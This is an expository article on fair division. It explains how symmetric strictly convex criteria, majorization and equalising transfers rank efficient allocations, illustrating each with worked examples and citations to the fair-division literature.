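# Symmetric strictly convex criteria for choosing among fair allocations

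## Allocations, value vectors and the problem of choosing among efficient divisions

Fair division is the study of how to share goods among people. A symmetric strictly convex criterion is a tool for choosing between possible divisions. Each division gives a list of numbers, one for the value each person places on their own share. The criterion turns this list into a single score, and a lower score means a better division. Swapping the numbers between people leaves the score unchanged. Moving value from a better-off person to a worse-off one lowers it, as long as the first person doesn't end up worse off than the second. A typical example is the sum of squares, which gives a score of 26 for shares worth 5 and 1, and 18 for shares worth 3 and 3.

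The problem arises in everyday life. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) mentions Course Match, which the Wharton School uses to allocate courses to students, and Spliddit, a website where people can split rent, taxi fares or belongings.

### Agents, goods and values

The agents are those who receive the goods. An agent is usually a person but can be a group. For example, Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations*, suggest treating each ethnic group that applies for public housing as one agent.

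A divisible good can be split among several agents in any proportions, while an indivisible good must go whole to one of them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mixed Fair Division* that estates and divorces usually involve both kinds, such as money alongside houses, cars and paintings. Divisible goods here are homogeneous, which means that half of one is worth half as much as the whole, as with money but not with a cake that has all its cherries on one side.

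A bundle is the set of goods that one agent receives. An allocation gives each agent one bundle, possibly empty, and assigns no good to more than one agent. It may leave some goods unassigned, which is convenient when nobody wants them.

Each agent has a valuation, which assigns a number to every bundle of goods. The empty bundle is worth 0, and extra goods never make a bundle worth less. A valuation is additive if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods. Additivity excludes some realistic valuations. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a right shoe, which is worthless without the left one, and a second refrigerator identical to the first. Additivity also fails for university courses, since a student gains nothing from a second course that meets at the same hour. Additive valuations are easier to report, because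 an agent gives one number per good instead of one for every possible bundle.

A cruder model allows each good only two values, 1 if the agent wants it and 0 if not. Halpern and colleagues defend this restriction by comparing it to approval voting, where voters mark the candidates they find acceptable. Their other reason is that, with two values, there are fair and efficient rules under which no agent can gain by lying. Once goods can take even three values, the only efficient rule that prevents such gains lets agents choose in a fixed order, each taking whatever they like from what is left.

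Divisible goods fit into the same scheme. Kawase, Nishimura and Sumita (2023), in *Fair Allocation with Binary Valuations for Mixed Divisible and Indivisible Goods*, describe an allocation by numbers πᵢₑ, the fraction of good e that goes to agent i. For an indivisible good every fraction is 0 or 1; for a divisible good it can be anything between. If vᵢₑ is the agent's value for the whole of good e, then agent i ends up with

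zᵢ = Σₑ vᵢₑ πᵢₑ.

The list z = (z₁, …, zₙ) is the value vector of the allocation. It doesn't record which goods each agent received or how the agents value each other's bundles. A convex criterion depends only on the value vector, so two allocations with the same vector get the same score.

### Efficiency and welfare

An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes some agent better off without making anyone worse off. Pareto optimality rules out waste but little else. For example, if one agent puts a positive value on every good, giving that agent everything is Pareto optimal.

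Other standards reduce the value vector to a number, or at least put vectors in order. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the values, and an allocation is utilitarian-optimal if it maximises that sum. Egalitarian welfare is the smallest value in the vector. Leximin refines it by maximising the smallest value, then the second smallest, and so on. Nash welfare is the product of the values. A maximum Nash welfare allocation first gives as many agents as possible a positive value and then maximises the product of those positive values. Without the first step, the rule could not distinguish between allocations when there are fewer indivisible goods than agents, because some agent would get nothing and every product would be 0.

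Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, place the product at a "sweet spot" between Bentham's sum and Rawls's minimum. Peters (2025), in *COMSOC Fair Division Lecture II*, makes this precise by stating that, for n agents, the nth root of the product is never below the smallest value and never above the average.

These standards can pull hard against each other. Peters and Amanatidis and colleagues both use the following values, which Peters attaches to a house, a teddy bear, a gem, a sweet and a football:

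| | House | Teddy bear | Gem | Sweet | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The sum is largest when each item goes to the agent who values it most. Agent 3 gets the house, agent 2 gets everything else, and agent 1 gets nothing, so the value vector is (0, 22, 20) and the total is 42. Leximin instead gives agent 1 the teddy bear and the football and agent 2 the gem and the sweet, for a vector of (9, 10, 20) and a total of 39. The largest product is 1,800, which is reached by both the leximin allocation and the one that moves the teddy bear to agent 2, with vector (6, 15, 20).

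Every item in this example has a single highest bidder, so only one allocation reaches the maximum sum of 42. A fairness criterion confined to utilitarian-optimal allocations would have to select it, even though it leaves at least one agent badly off. Ties for the largest sum are unusual when agents report finely graded values.

When each agent values each good at 0 or 1, however, Pareto optimality and utilitarian optimality are the same, as Halpern and colleagues observe. If a wanted good is unassigned or held by an agent who doesn't want it, giving it to one who does makes that agent better off and nobody worse off. A Pareto optimal allocation must therefore give every wanted good to someone who wants it, so its total value is the number of wanted goods, the most any allocation can reach. Conversely, an allocation with the largest total is Pareto optimal, because making one agent better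 off at nobody's expense would raise the total. Maximizing the total no longer requires sacrificing anyone for a few extra points, but it doesn't help choose among efficient allocations, because they all have the same total.

### Three agents and six goods

In one example, three agents, A, B and C, divide six indivisible goods, each worth 0 or 1 to each agent. Only A wants the first three. The other three are the A/B, A/C and B/C goods, each wanted only by the two agents in its name.

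An efficient allocation has to give A the three goods that nobody else wants. Each contested good can then go to either of two agents, which makes eight efficient allocations:

| B/C good goes to | A/B good goes to | A/C good goes to | Value vector (A, B, C) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | (5, 1, 0) | 26 |
| C | A | A | (5, 0, 1) | 26 |
| B | B | A | (4, 2, 0) | 20 |
| C | A | C | (4, 0, 2) | 20 |
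| B | A | C | (4, 1, 1) | 18 |
| C | B | A | (4, 1, 1) | 18 |
| B | B | C | (3, 2, 1) | 14 |
| C | B | C | (3, 1, 2) | 14 |

All of these allocations have a total value of 6 and are Pareto optimal. So neither efficiency nor the sum gives a reason to prefer (3, 2, 1) to (5, 1, 0), though most people would want one. In (5, 1, 0), C gets nothing, while A gets three uncontested goods and both of the contested goods that A wants.

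Maximizing the smallest value eliminates the first four rows of the table, where it is 0, but doesn't distinguish among the last four, where it is 1. It also doesn't rule out waste. Throwing away the A/B good changes the vector (3, 2, 1) to (3, 1, 1) and leaves the smallest value at 1, even though two people wanted that good.

Requiring an allocation to be envy-free, meaning that no agent would rather have another's bundle, does not always determine which efficient allocation to choose. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, give an example with two agents and eight goods. Agent 1 wants the first four goods and agent 2 wants the last six, so both want the third and fourth. If agent 1 gets both, the value vector is (4, 4). If agent 2 gets both, it is (2, 6). Both allocations are efficient and envy-free. In the second, agent 1 does not envy agent 2 because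 each bundle contains two goods that agent 1 wants.

This kind of tie has caused trouble in practice. In January 2016 a Spliddit user, one of four brothers dividing an inheritance of more than thirty pieces of furniture, tried the site's demonstration version with three people and five goods, each worth 200 points to every person. The program gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others, and the user wrote in to ask why. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that the program looked for the strongest fairness guarantee it could meet, which in this case was only that everyone should get at least 200 points, and then maximised the sum. A 3–1–1 split and a 2–2–1 split both meet that guarantee and both add up to 1,000 points, so the program had no reason to prefer the more even split. That May, Spliddit switched to maximum Nash welfare, which chooses 2–2–1 because multiplying the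 numbers of goods people receive gives 4, compared with 3 for 3–1–1.

### Scoring by the sum of squares

Squaring increases large values proportionally more than small ones, so among vectors with the same total, the sum of squares is high when one agent holds a lot and low when the values are close together. It is 9 for Spliddit's 2–2–1 split and 11 for 3–1–1. In the table it ranges from 26 down to 14, and the two allocations that give A only the three undisputed goods rank best.

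With the total fixed, ranking by the sum of squares is the same as ranking by variance. The average value in the table is 2, and the squared distances from 2 add up to the sum of squares minus 12, which gives 14, 8, 6 and 2 for the four levels.

The total must be fixed because the sum of squares gets worse as anyone's value rises. Without that restriction, the best allocation would give nobody anything, and the wasteful vector (3, 1, 1), which scores 11, would beat both of the winners. Kawase and colleagues avoid this by considering only utilitarian-optimal allocations, as do Benabbou and colleagues, so the criterion only breaks ties among allocations that already have the highest total value. When goods are worth 0 or 1, this excludes no Pareto optimal allocations, since these are exactly the utilitarian-optimal ones. In the example with the house and the football, the same restriction would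 have left agent 1 with nothing.

In *Decreasing Minimization on M-convex Sets*, Frank and Murota (2020) introduce the sum of squares with three vectors that each total 4, (1, 3, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 1). The scores are 10, 8 and 6, and they remark that the vector with the highest score "is felt less 'fair'" than the other two. I agree that it is less fair, but the remark appeals to intuition about one small case. It gives no reason to use the power 2 rather than 3, or to use a power at all.

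The choice of criterion might also not matter. Minimizing the sum of cubes gives the same two winners from the table, with a score of 36 against 66 for the runners-up. Leximin also gives these winners, as does maximizing the product, which is 6 for the winners, 4 for (4, 1, 1) and 0 everywhere else. Harvey, Ladner and colleagues (2005), in *Semi-Matchings for Bipartite Graphs and Load Balancing*, found the same agreement when spreading tasks evenly across machines that can each run only some of the tasks. An assignment that minimizes the total time tasks take to finish also minimizes every cost that adds up the same strictly convex function of each machine's load. This agreement doesn't hold in every setting. Kawase and colleagues have examples with both divisible and indivisible goods in which different convex criteria choose different allocations.

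The vectors (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) tie for best. They contain the same numbers with B and C swapped, and the allocations behind them differ only in who gets the B/C good. If that good were divisible, B and C could take half each, giving a single best vector of (3, 1.5, 1.5) with a score of 13.5. Frank and Murota show that, in general, there is a single best vector when every good is divisible and there are typically several when none is. It isn't clear from one example whether the vectors that tie for best must always be rearrangements of the same numbers.

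## What symmetry and strict convexity require of a criterion

A convex criterion scores each value vector z = (z₁, …, zₙ) with a symmetric, strictly convex function Φ. Symmetry makes the criterion impartial between agents, and strict convexity makes a compromise between two equally good vectors better than either. Together, these properties ensure that the score improves whenever value moves from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, which neither property ensures alone.

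### Symmetry

Φ is symmetric if rearranging the entries of a vector never changes its score:

Φ(z₁, …, zₙ) = Φ(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n)) for every permutation σ.

In the example with six goods, (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) differ only in whether B or C gets two goods, so they tie under every convex criterion. Economists call this property anonymity or impartiality. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship take it for granted that a measure of inequality should not depend on who has which income.

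Symmetry rules out giving some agents extra weight. If the agents are ethnic groups applying for public housing, a symmetric criterion gives a group of 50 applicants the same weight as a group of 500. Anyone who thinks the larger group should get more flats has to reflect that in the values, for instance by counting flats per applicant.

Symmetry alone does not make a criterion favor equality. Minus the sum of squares is symmetric, but minimizing it favors values that are further apart.

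### Strict convexity

A mixture of two vectors x and y is a vector λx + (1 − λ)y, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each agent's entry is a weighted average of that agent's values in x and y. Φ is strictly convex if a mixture always scores lower than the same weighted average of the two scores:

Φ(λx + (1 − λ)y) < λΦ(x) + (1 − λ)Φ(y) whenever x ≠ y and 0 < λ < 1.

For example, (5, 1) and (1, 5) each have a sum of squares of 26, while their midpoint, (3, 3), has 18. This mixture is not a lottery. It gives both agents a value of 3, whereas tossing a coin between (5, 1) and (1, 5) would still leave one agent with 5 and the other with 1.

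Kawase and colleagues require the inequality for all real vectors, because divisible goods can give agents fractional values. When every good is indivisible and worth 0 or 1, all values are whole numbers. For this case, Frank and Murota, like Benabbou and colleagues, define Φ only on whole-number vectors and require the inequality only where the mixture is also a whole-number vector. For example, the inequality has to hold for the mixture (3, 2, 1), which is a third of the way from (4, 1, 1) to (1, 4, 1), but the mixture halfway between (4, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1) imposes no condition because it is (3.5, 1.5, 1).

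For a function φ of one whole number, the condition reduces to a simple test:

φ(k − 1) + φ(k + 1) > 2φ(k) for every whole number k.

Strict convexity requires each step up to add more to φ than the step before. Squaring meets this condition, since going from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 adds 1, 3, 5 and 7.

A criterion can pass the test on whole numbers and still fail it on the real numbers between them. *Recent Progress on Integrally Convex Functions* (2022) describes how to extend a convex function of one whole number to all real numbers by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. Doing this to the squares gives a function that is convex but not strictly convex. Between 0 and 1 it equals z, so (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) both score 1, although the second vector is more equal. The sum of the ordinary squares gives them 0.68 and 0.5. With divisible goods, the criterion therefore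 has to satisfy the inequality for real vectors.

### Why an equalising transfer lowers the score

Suppose agent j has more than agent i, and call the gap d = zⱼ − zᵢ. An equalising transfer moves an amount ε from j to i, with 0 < ε < d, so both agents end up strictly between their old levels.

Let y be the vector z with the values of i and j swapped. By symmetry, Φ(y) = Φ(z). The swap amounts to moving the whole gap d from j to i, while the transfer moves only ε, so the vector after the transfer is a fraction ε/d of the way from z to y:

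z′ = (1 − ε/d)z + (ε/d)y.

Agent j's entry, for instance, is zⱼ − (ε/d)(zⱼ − zᵢ) = zⱼ − ε. Strict convexity now gives

Φ(z′) < (1 − ε/d)Φ(z) + (ε/d)Φ(y) = Φ(z).

So the transfer lowers the score. Kawase and colleagues, Benabbou and colleagues, and Frank and Murota all use this argument.

Take the allocation with vector (4, 1, 1) in which A has the A/B good, and give that good to B. The new vector is (3, 2, 1). The gap between A and B was 3 and the transfer is 1, so ε/d is 1/3. Swapping A and B gives (1, 4, 1), and

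(2/3)(4, 1, 1) + (1/3)(1, 4, 1) = (3, 2, 1).

Every symmetric strictly convex criterion Φ gives (4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) the same score and (3, 2, 1) a lower one. For the sum of squares, the scores are 18, 18 and 14. No allocation produces (1, 4, 1), since B wants only two goods, but the proof only requires Φ to be defined at that vector.

With whole numbers the smallest transfer is 1, so the gap must be at least 2. If the gap is 1, transferring one unit swaps the two values and leaves the score unchanged. This is why the score is the same whoever gets the B/C good when the vector is (3, 2, 1).

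The result is a strict form of what economists call the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. Schwartz and Winship add the usual condition that the transfer must not leave the poorer person richer than the other. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) also limits the transfer to half the gap, but notes that symmetry extends the principle to any transfer smaller than the whole gap. A transfer of more than half the gap has the same effect as making a smaller one and then swapping the two people's amounts. For example, moving 2 from A to B turns (4, 1, 1) into (2, 3, 1), which has the same score as (3, 2, 1), the result of moving 1.

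If Φ is convex but not strictly convex, the same steps show only that an equalising transfer can't raise the score. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) adopts this weaker principle, under which a transfer need not improve anything.

Symmetry is just as necessary. The function 2z₁² + z₂² is strictly convex, but it equals 6 at (1, 2) and 6.75 at (1.5, 1.5), so it ranks the equal split as worse.

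The argument also depends on the total staying the same, because mixing a vector with a rearrangement of itself can't change the total. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) lists a much more demanding axiom, Strong Equity, which symmetry and strict convexity don't imply. It counts any narrowing of the gap between two people as an improvement if the poorer one gains and the richer one loses, however much the total falls. For example, it ranks (3, 2) above (100, 1).

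### Which functions qualify

The vectors (4, 2, 0), (4, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1) are useful for comparing functions because a single equalising transfer turns each into the next. First B gives one unit to C, and then A gives one unit to B. A symmetric strictly convex criterion must give a lower score after each transfer.

| Φ | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | Strictly convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
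| Sum of squares | 20 | 18 | 14 | Yes |
| Sum of z ln z | 6.93 | 5.55 | 4.68 | Yes |
| Sum of 2ᶻ | 21 | 20 | 14 | Yes |
| Sum of 2⁻ᶻ | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Minus the sum of ln z | infinite | −1.39 | −1.79 | On positive values |
| Plain sum | 6 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Sum of pairwise differences | 8 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Minus the product | 0 | −4 | −6 | No |

The first five functions are separable: they apply one function φ to each agent's value and add up the results. If φ is strictly convex, so is the sum. The step test confirms that z ln z is strictly convex, with 0 ln 0 taken as 0, since its steps from 0 to 4 are 0, 1.39, 1.91 and 2.25. For 2ᶻ, every step is twice the one before. The steps of 2⁻ᶻ are negative but still increase, from −1/2 to −1/4 to −1/8. The best-off agents contribute most to the sum of 2ᶻ, while the worst-off contribute most to the sum of 2⁻ᶻ.

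Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, set ln 0 to minus infinity, so minus the sum of logarithms is infinite whenever an agent has nothing. This criterion therefore gives (5, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) the same score, even though an equalising transfer turns the first into the second. Kawase and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small positive constant to each value. With a constant of 0.01, the product of the adjusted values is about 0.051 for (5, 1, 0) and 0.081 for (4, 2, 0), so the more equal vector ranks higher. Celine and colleagues also discuss the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/z, which is 0 at z = 0 and so needs no added constant. Each extra unit adds less to the sum than the one before, so minus the harmonic sum is strictly convex on whole numbers.

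The plain sum fails because it is linear, so a mixture scores exactly the average. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, include the sum in their class of welfare functions, but they require only that greater equality not make things worse. The maximum is convex but not strictly convex, because it changes only when the highest value changes. When B gives a unit to C, A still has 4, so the score does not change.

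The sum of pairwise differences comes closer to meeting the requirements. Its score falls with every equalising transfer, but it isn't strictly convex. The vectors (4, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2) score 8 and 0, and (3, 2, 1), halfway between them, scores 4, which is exactly the average. The Gini index is a rescaled form of this sum. Both are Schur-convex, which means that their score never rises after an equalising transfer, but a Schur-convex function need not be strictly convex. Frank and Murota also consider a version that counts only the part of each difference above some threshold K. Its score can stay the same after an equalising transfer. With K = 2, for example, (3, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2) both score 0.

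A convex criterion doesn't have to be separable. Adding the sum of pairwise differences to the sum of squares gives a strictly convex function, because adding a convex function preserves the strict inequality. Raising agent C from 1 to 2 always adds 3 to the sum of squares, which is separable. In the combined function, it adds only 1 if A and B both have 4, since C is catching up with them, but it adds 5 if they both have 0. Schwartz and Winship point out that an additive welfare function assumes that what each person's welfare contributes is independent of how everyone else is doing. The transfer inequality doesn't require this assumption.

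### Minus the product, and why the ordering matters

Kawase and colleagues use minus the product of the values as Φ in an example with one divisible good, one indivisible good and three agents who want both. The best allocation gives the indivisible good to one agent and half of the divisible good to each of the others, for a vector of (1, 1/2, 1/2). But minus the product is not a convex function. It equals −11 at (1, 1, 11) and −63 at (3, 3, 7), an average of −37, so convexity would require −37 or less at their midpoint, (2, 2, 9). The value there is −36. All three vectors have a total of 13, so the function is not convex even when the total is fixed.

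Minus the product still works in the example because it ranks vectors with only positive entries in the same order as minus the sum of the logarithms of their entries, which is strictly convex. The orders match because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm is increasing. On these vectors, both functions have the same minimisers, and both decrease with every equalising transfer. The allocation that gives (1, 1/2, 1/2) is therefore an optimum of a strictly convex criterion, even though minus the product isn't convex.

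A criterion is better thought of as an ordering of value vectors than as a formula. Squaring the sum of squares changes the scores and destroys separability, but the ranking stays the same. The proof of the transfer inequality also depends only on the ranking, since it starts from two vectors with equal scores and needs only that a mixture of them scores lower. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) traces the same point through the economics of inequality. Atkinson first studied sums of one concave function of each person's income, and work published in 1973 extended the result to symmetric, increasing functions that are only quasi-concave, which means a mixture is never worse than the worse of the two vectors in it.

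Neither formula can distinguish between vectors that contain a zero, such as (5, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0). This doesn't matter if some allocation gives everyone a positive value, because a vector with a zero is then never chosen. Otherwise, one needs either the added constant or the two-step definition of maximum Nash welfare.

### Two guards against waste

The transfer inequality compares only vectors with the same total. Symmetry and strict convexity do not imply that more value is better than less, and the functions in the table differ on this. The sum of 2ᶻ and the sum of squares are both lowest when nobody gets anything. The sum of z ln z is 0 for both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The sum of 2⁻ᶻ and minus the sum of logarithms fall, as they should, whenever someone gains.

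One guard is the restriction to utilitarian-optimal allocations, under which any convex criterion will do.

The other guard is to consider all allocations but maximise a symmetric function Ψ that is strictly concave and strictly increasing. Strictly concave means −Ψ is strictly convex, so Ψ rises with every equalising transfer. Strictly increasing means Ψ also rises whenever one agent gains and nobody loses, so its maximum is Pareto optimal. Celine and colleagues make this assumption for additive welfarist rules, which maximise a sum of one function f of each agent's value, and warn that the chosen allocation may otherwise fail to be Pareto optimal. For example, if f were flat above 2, a rule could discard an agent's third good even though the agent wanted it.

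However, an increasing function doesn't guarantee an egalitarian rule. Maximising the sum of squares is also an additive welfarist rule, and in the example with six goods it would choose (5, 1, 0) or (5, 0, 1), the most unequal vectors available. Requiring the function to be strictly concave prevents this.

For the same function, the two guards select the same allocations whenever every Pareto optimal allocation is utilitarian-optimal. Any allocation that maximises Ψ is Pareto optimal, so it then also has the highest total, and considering only utilitarian-optimal allocations excludes no maximisers. This condition holds when each agent values each good at 0 or 1. Benabbou and colleagues prove that it also holds for matroid rank valuations, where each extra good adds 0 or 1 to a bundle and never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. They show that if the total is below its maximum,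 there is a chain of reassignments in which each agent before the last takes a new good and releases an old one at no loss, the next agent takes the released good, and the last agent gains 1. The original allocation was therefore not Pareto optimal.

With more finely graded values, the guards can lead to very different allocations. Benabbou and colleagues give an example in which three people can each use only one item:

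| | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The largest possible total is 4.9, which requires giving item 2 to Charlie and item 1 to either Alice or Bob. The other gets nothing, and under the first guard no choice of Φ can change that. If we instead maximise the sum of logarithms over all allocations, all three people get something, with values of 2, 1 and 0.1, but the total falls to 3.1.

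Dropping the restriction doesn't guarantee this result, though. The square root is also increasing and strictly concave, but the sum of square roots is 3.12 for values of 0, 2 and 2.9 and 2.73 for 2, 1 and 0.1, so it selects the allocations with the largest total. Under the second guard, the choice of Ψ determines how much total value can be lost to help those with the least.

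## Transfers, majorization and the comparisons on which all criteria agree

An equalising transfer changes the values of only two agents, but two allocations often differ for many more. If a chain of such transfers leads from one value vector to the other, every convex criterion gives the lower score to the vector at the end. Majorization tests whether such a chain exists, using only a few additions.

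### Partial sums and the Lorenz curve

Let x and y be value vectors with n entries each, and write Xₖ and Yₖ for the sums of their k largest entries. Then x is majorized by y if

Xₖ ≤ Yₖ for k = 1, …, n − 1, and Xₙ = Yₙ.

So the best-off agent in x has no more than the best-off agent in y, the two best-off agents together have no more, and so on, while the totals are equal. The best-off agent in x doesn't have to be the best-off agent in y.

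*Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (Frank and Murota, 2018) adds up the largest entries, as here. *Majorization* (Arnold, 2007) adds up the smallest and reverses the inequality. Because the totals are equal, the k best-off agents have less in x exactly when the other n − k have more, so the two definitions agree.

In the example with six goods, the eight efficient allocations give four different sets of numbers:

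| Value vector | Largest | Two largest | Share of the poorest | Share of the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2/6 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 5 | 1/6 | 3/6 |

The partial sums never rise from one row to the next, so each vector is majorized by all those above it.

The last two columns are points on the Lorenz curve, which shows the share of the total held by the poorest third, half or any other fraction of the population. If everyone has the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal, and the more unequal the values, the further it falls below that line. Mosler states in *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures* that, for vectors with equal totals and no negative entries, x is majorized by y exactly when the Lorenz curve of x is nowhere below that of y. Economists then say that x Lorenz-dominates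 y. If the curves cross, neither vector is majorized by the other.

Lorenz introduced the curve in 1905 to describe the distribution of wealth, and Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya named majorization in 1934. According to Arnold, researchers in many fields kept reinventing the idea under other names until Marshall and Olkin collected the theory in a book in 1979. Majorization reached economics in the late 1960s, according to Mosler.

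### Four equivalent conditions

The classical theorem, which goes back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya and appears in the later edition of the 1979 book by Marshall, Olkin and Arnold, is that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. x is majorized by y.
2. A finite chain of equalising transfers turns y into x, apart from the order of the entries.
3. x = Dy for some doubly stochastic matrix D, which is a square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1.
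4. φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ) ≤ φ(y₁) + … + φ(yₙ) for every convex function φ of one variable.

Each condition leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first.

If y majorizes x, a series of equalising transfers can turn y into x, up to the order of the entries. With both vectors sorted from largest to smallest, let p be the last position where y has more than x, and q the first position after p where y has less. Both exist if the sorted vectors differ, because y's partial sums from the top are at least as large as x's and the totals are equal. Moving value in y from p to q until one of these two entries matches x is an equalising transfer, because y's entry at p stays at or above x's entry there, its entry at q stays at or below x's entry there, and x's entry at p is at least as large as its entry at q. The new vector still majorizes x and matches it in at least one more position, so n −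 1 transfers are always enough.

For example, (5, 5, 4) is majorized by (10, 2, 2), since the partial sums are 5, 10 and 14 against 10, 12 and 14. The first entry of (10, 2, 2) is 5 too high and the second is 3 too low, so the first transfer moves 3:

(10, 2, 2) → (7, 5, 2) → (5, 5, 4).

The second transfer moves the remaining 2 from the first entry to the third. The sum of squares falls from 108 to 78 and then to 66. As before, the intermediate vector (7, 5, 2) need not come from any allocation. Chong's *An Induction Theorem for Rearrangements* (1976) extends this part of the theorem and traces it to a lemma in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book.

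**From transfers to averages.** Since a transfer mixes a vector with a copy in which two entries have traded places, every new entry is a weighted average of the old ones, and the weights form a doubly stochastic matrix. Carrying out several transfers in a row multiplies their matrices, and the product is doubly stochastic too. For the chain above it gives

5 = (15 × 10 + 9 × 2 + 16 × 2)/40,
5 = (15 × 10 + 25 × 2 + 0 × 2)/40,
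4 = (10 × 10 + 6 × 2 + 24 × 2)/40.

The weights 15, 9 and 16 in the first row add up to 40, and so do 15, 15 and 10 in the first column.

**From averages to convex sums.** *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* (2007) traces this step to a short paper that Schur published in 1923. Since xᵢ is an average of the entries of y, a convex φ satisfies

φ(xᵢ) ≤ Dᵢ₁φ(y₁) + … + Dᵢₙφ(yₙ).

Summing these inequalities over i gives condition 4, because the weights on each φ(yⱼ) form a column of D and so add up to 1.

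**From convex sums back to partial sums.** The functions φ(z) = z and φ(z) = −z are both convex, so condition 4 implies that x and y have equal totals. Now let a be the kth largest entry of y, and take the convex function φ(z) = max(z − a, 0). The sum of φ over the entries of y is Yₖ − ka, and the sum over the entries of x is at least Xₖ − ka. Condition 4 therefore gives Xₖ ≤ Yₖ.

This last step uses very few convex functions. When the totals are equal, it is enough to check the excess above every threshold. Frank and Murota point this out, as do Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg (2026) in *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal*.

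Condition 4 covers only separable criteria, but a theorem that Birkhoff published in 1946 gives the same result for the others. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of matrices that merely rearrange entries, so x is a mixture of rearrangements of y. For example,

(5, 5, 4) = 3/8 (10, 2, 2) + 3/8 (2, 10, 2) + 1/4 (2, 2, 10).

The argument for a single transfer then also applies. The three vectors on the right have equal scores, so their mixture has a lower score.

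### Where the criteria must agree and where they can't

If x is majorized by y and isn't a rearrangement of it, the chain contains at least one equalising transfer, so every convex criterion gives x a strictly lower score. If x is a rearrangement of y, every convex criterion scores the two equally. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) define equity by this kind of unanimity. They compare ways of protecting buildings against earthquakes, and count one as more equitable than another if its sum is at least as low for every convex φ. For three buildings, protection levels of (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) are more equitable than (1, 1, 0).

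Suppose instead that the totals are equal but neither vector majorizes the other. Then the total excess above some threshold is smaller in x, and the total excess above some other threshold is smaller in y. These excess functions are convex but not strictly convex. Adding a small enough multiple of the sum of squares makes them strictly convex without changing either comparison, so two strictly convex criteria rank x and y in opposite orders. Majorization therefore identifies all the comparisons on which the criteria agree.

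Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria*, give the example of dividing 14 goods among three agents as (0, 5, 9) or (2, 2, 10). The first vector has the smaller largest entry, but its two largest entries add up to 14, while those of the second add up to 12.

| Criterion | (0, 5, 9) | (2, 2, 10) | More equal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of h(h − 1)/2 | 46 | 47 | (0, 5, 9) |
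| Sum of squares | 106 | 108 | (0, 5, 9) |
| Sum of pairwise differences | 18 | 16 | (2, 2, 10) |
| Sum of 2⁻ᶻ | 1.03 | 0.50 | (2, 2, 10) |

Here h is the number of goods an agent gets. The first two criteria always agree when the total is fixed, because h(h − 1)/2 = h²/2 − h/2 and the h/2 terms add up to a constant. The sum of pairwise differences isn't strictly convex, but the sum of 2⁻ᶻ is, so the disagreement also arises between strictly convex criteria.

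Going from (0, 5, 9) to (2, 2, 10) takes 3 from the middle agent and gives 2 to the poorest and 1 to the richest. The transfer to the poorest reduces inequality, while the transfer to the richest increases it. Which effect matters more depends on how much weight the criterion puts on each end of the distribution, so equalising transfers alone cannot settle the comparison. Leximin, which starts from the worst-off agent, selects (2, 2, 10), while leximax, which starts from the best-off, selects (0, 5, 9).

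One vector can be better than another by both leximin and leximax without being majorized by it. Frank and Murota show this with the vectors (2, 2, −2, −2) and (3, 0, 0, −3). The first has the smaller maximum and the larger minimum, so it is better by both criteria. But its two largest entries add up to 4, while those of the second add up to 3, so the second does not majorize it.

Adding 3 to every entry changes none of these comparisons and gives (5, 5, 1, 1) and (6, 3, 3, 0), values that could come from dividing goods. The sum of squares is lower for the first vector, at 52 against 54. The sum of distances from the average of 3 is lower for the second, at 6 against 8, since two of its agents get exactly the average. Adding a tenth of the squared distances makes this second criterion strictly convex, and the second vector still has the lower total, at 7.8 against 9.6.

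This can't happen with three agents, because the only partial sums to check are the largest value and the sum of the two largest, which is the total minus the smallest value. A vector that is better by both leximin and leximax passes both checks. With four or more agents, criteria can also disagree about the middle of the distribution.

### Vectors with different totals

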